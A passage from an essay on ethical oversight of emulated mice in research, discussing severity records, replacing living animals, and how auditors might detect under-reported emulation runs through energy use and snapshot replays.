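However, a program could fill in most of the form by logging the speed ratio, the subjective time, the resets, the snapshot and the number of instances. Staff have to check living mice in person every day. For an emulation, people would still have to choose the signs, set the limits between levels and estimate the probability of feeling. The European Commission's 2012 guidance warns against systems for living animals that are "unnecessarily bureaucratic and time-consuming", and the same warning should apply here.

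The record can also support replacing living animals with emulations. Suppose the same study of early pain would take 40 living mice, ten for each dose, and each would spend one day in severe pain, for a total of 40 severe days. The emulation project has at most 20. At the committee's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the emulation can feel, its expected total is two severe days, or 0.4 if duplicates do not count. A committee that saw only "severe" for both designs could not make this comparison. The emulation might still replace only part of the study, because all its instances are versions of one mouse.

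Emulations could also make the remaining animal experiments gentler. The 2012 guidance lists computer studies among the information laboratories should use when designing assessment sheets for animals. If a record showed that an emulated mouse's pain peaked six hours after surgery, staff would know when to check living mice, provided the model was accurate.

### Who would check the record?

The laboratory running the experiment would fill in the record and would have an interest in reporting low numbers. Chomanski doubts that official oversight would solve this. He points out that regulators are as imperfect as researchers and cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people and animals in their care.

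He suggests that human emulations might earn money and pay agencies to protect them, but that emulated animals couldn't. He proposes that outsiders with legal standing could sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give them a reason to look for abuse. He recognises that these outsiders would profit from abuse, and suggests that laboratories could buy liability insurance against such claims. No country has such a system for emulations.

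A severity record would be an obvious source of evidence for lawsuits of this kind, so laboratories would have a further reason to understate the harm or to keep no record. The rule that missing information counts as severe would help with gaps in a record, but not with runs that a laboratory never mentions.

Chomanski suggests in passing that agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, and the same method could expose unreported runs. The project above used 20 instances for 14 clock days each, or 280 instance-days. If the laboratory's electricity or cloud bill corresponds to 600 instance-days, an auditor should ask what the other 320 were for.

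An auditor could test the log by replaying a few quiet days and comparing the results with the saved snapshots. Replaying day 100 would risk repeating the severe pain. Before the run begins, the auditor should install the program that records the signs, so that nobody has to replay the painful days.
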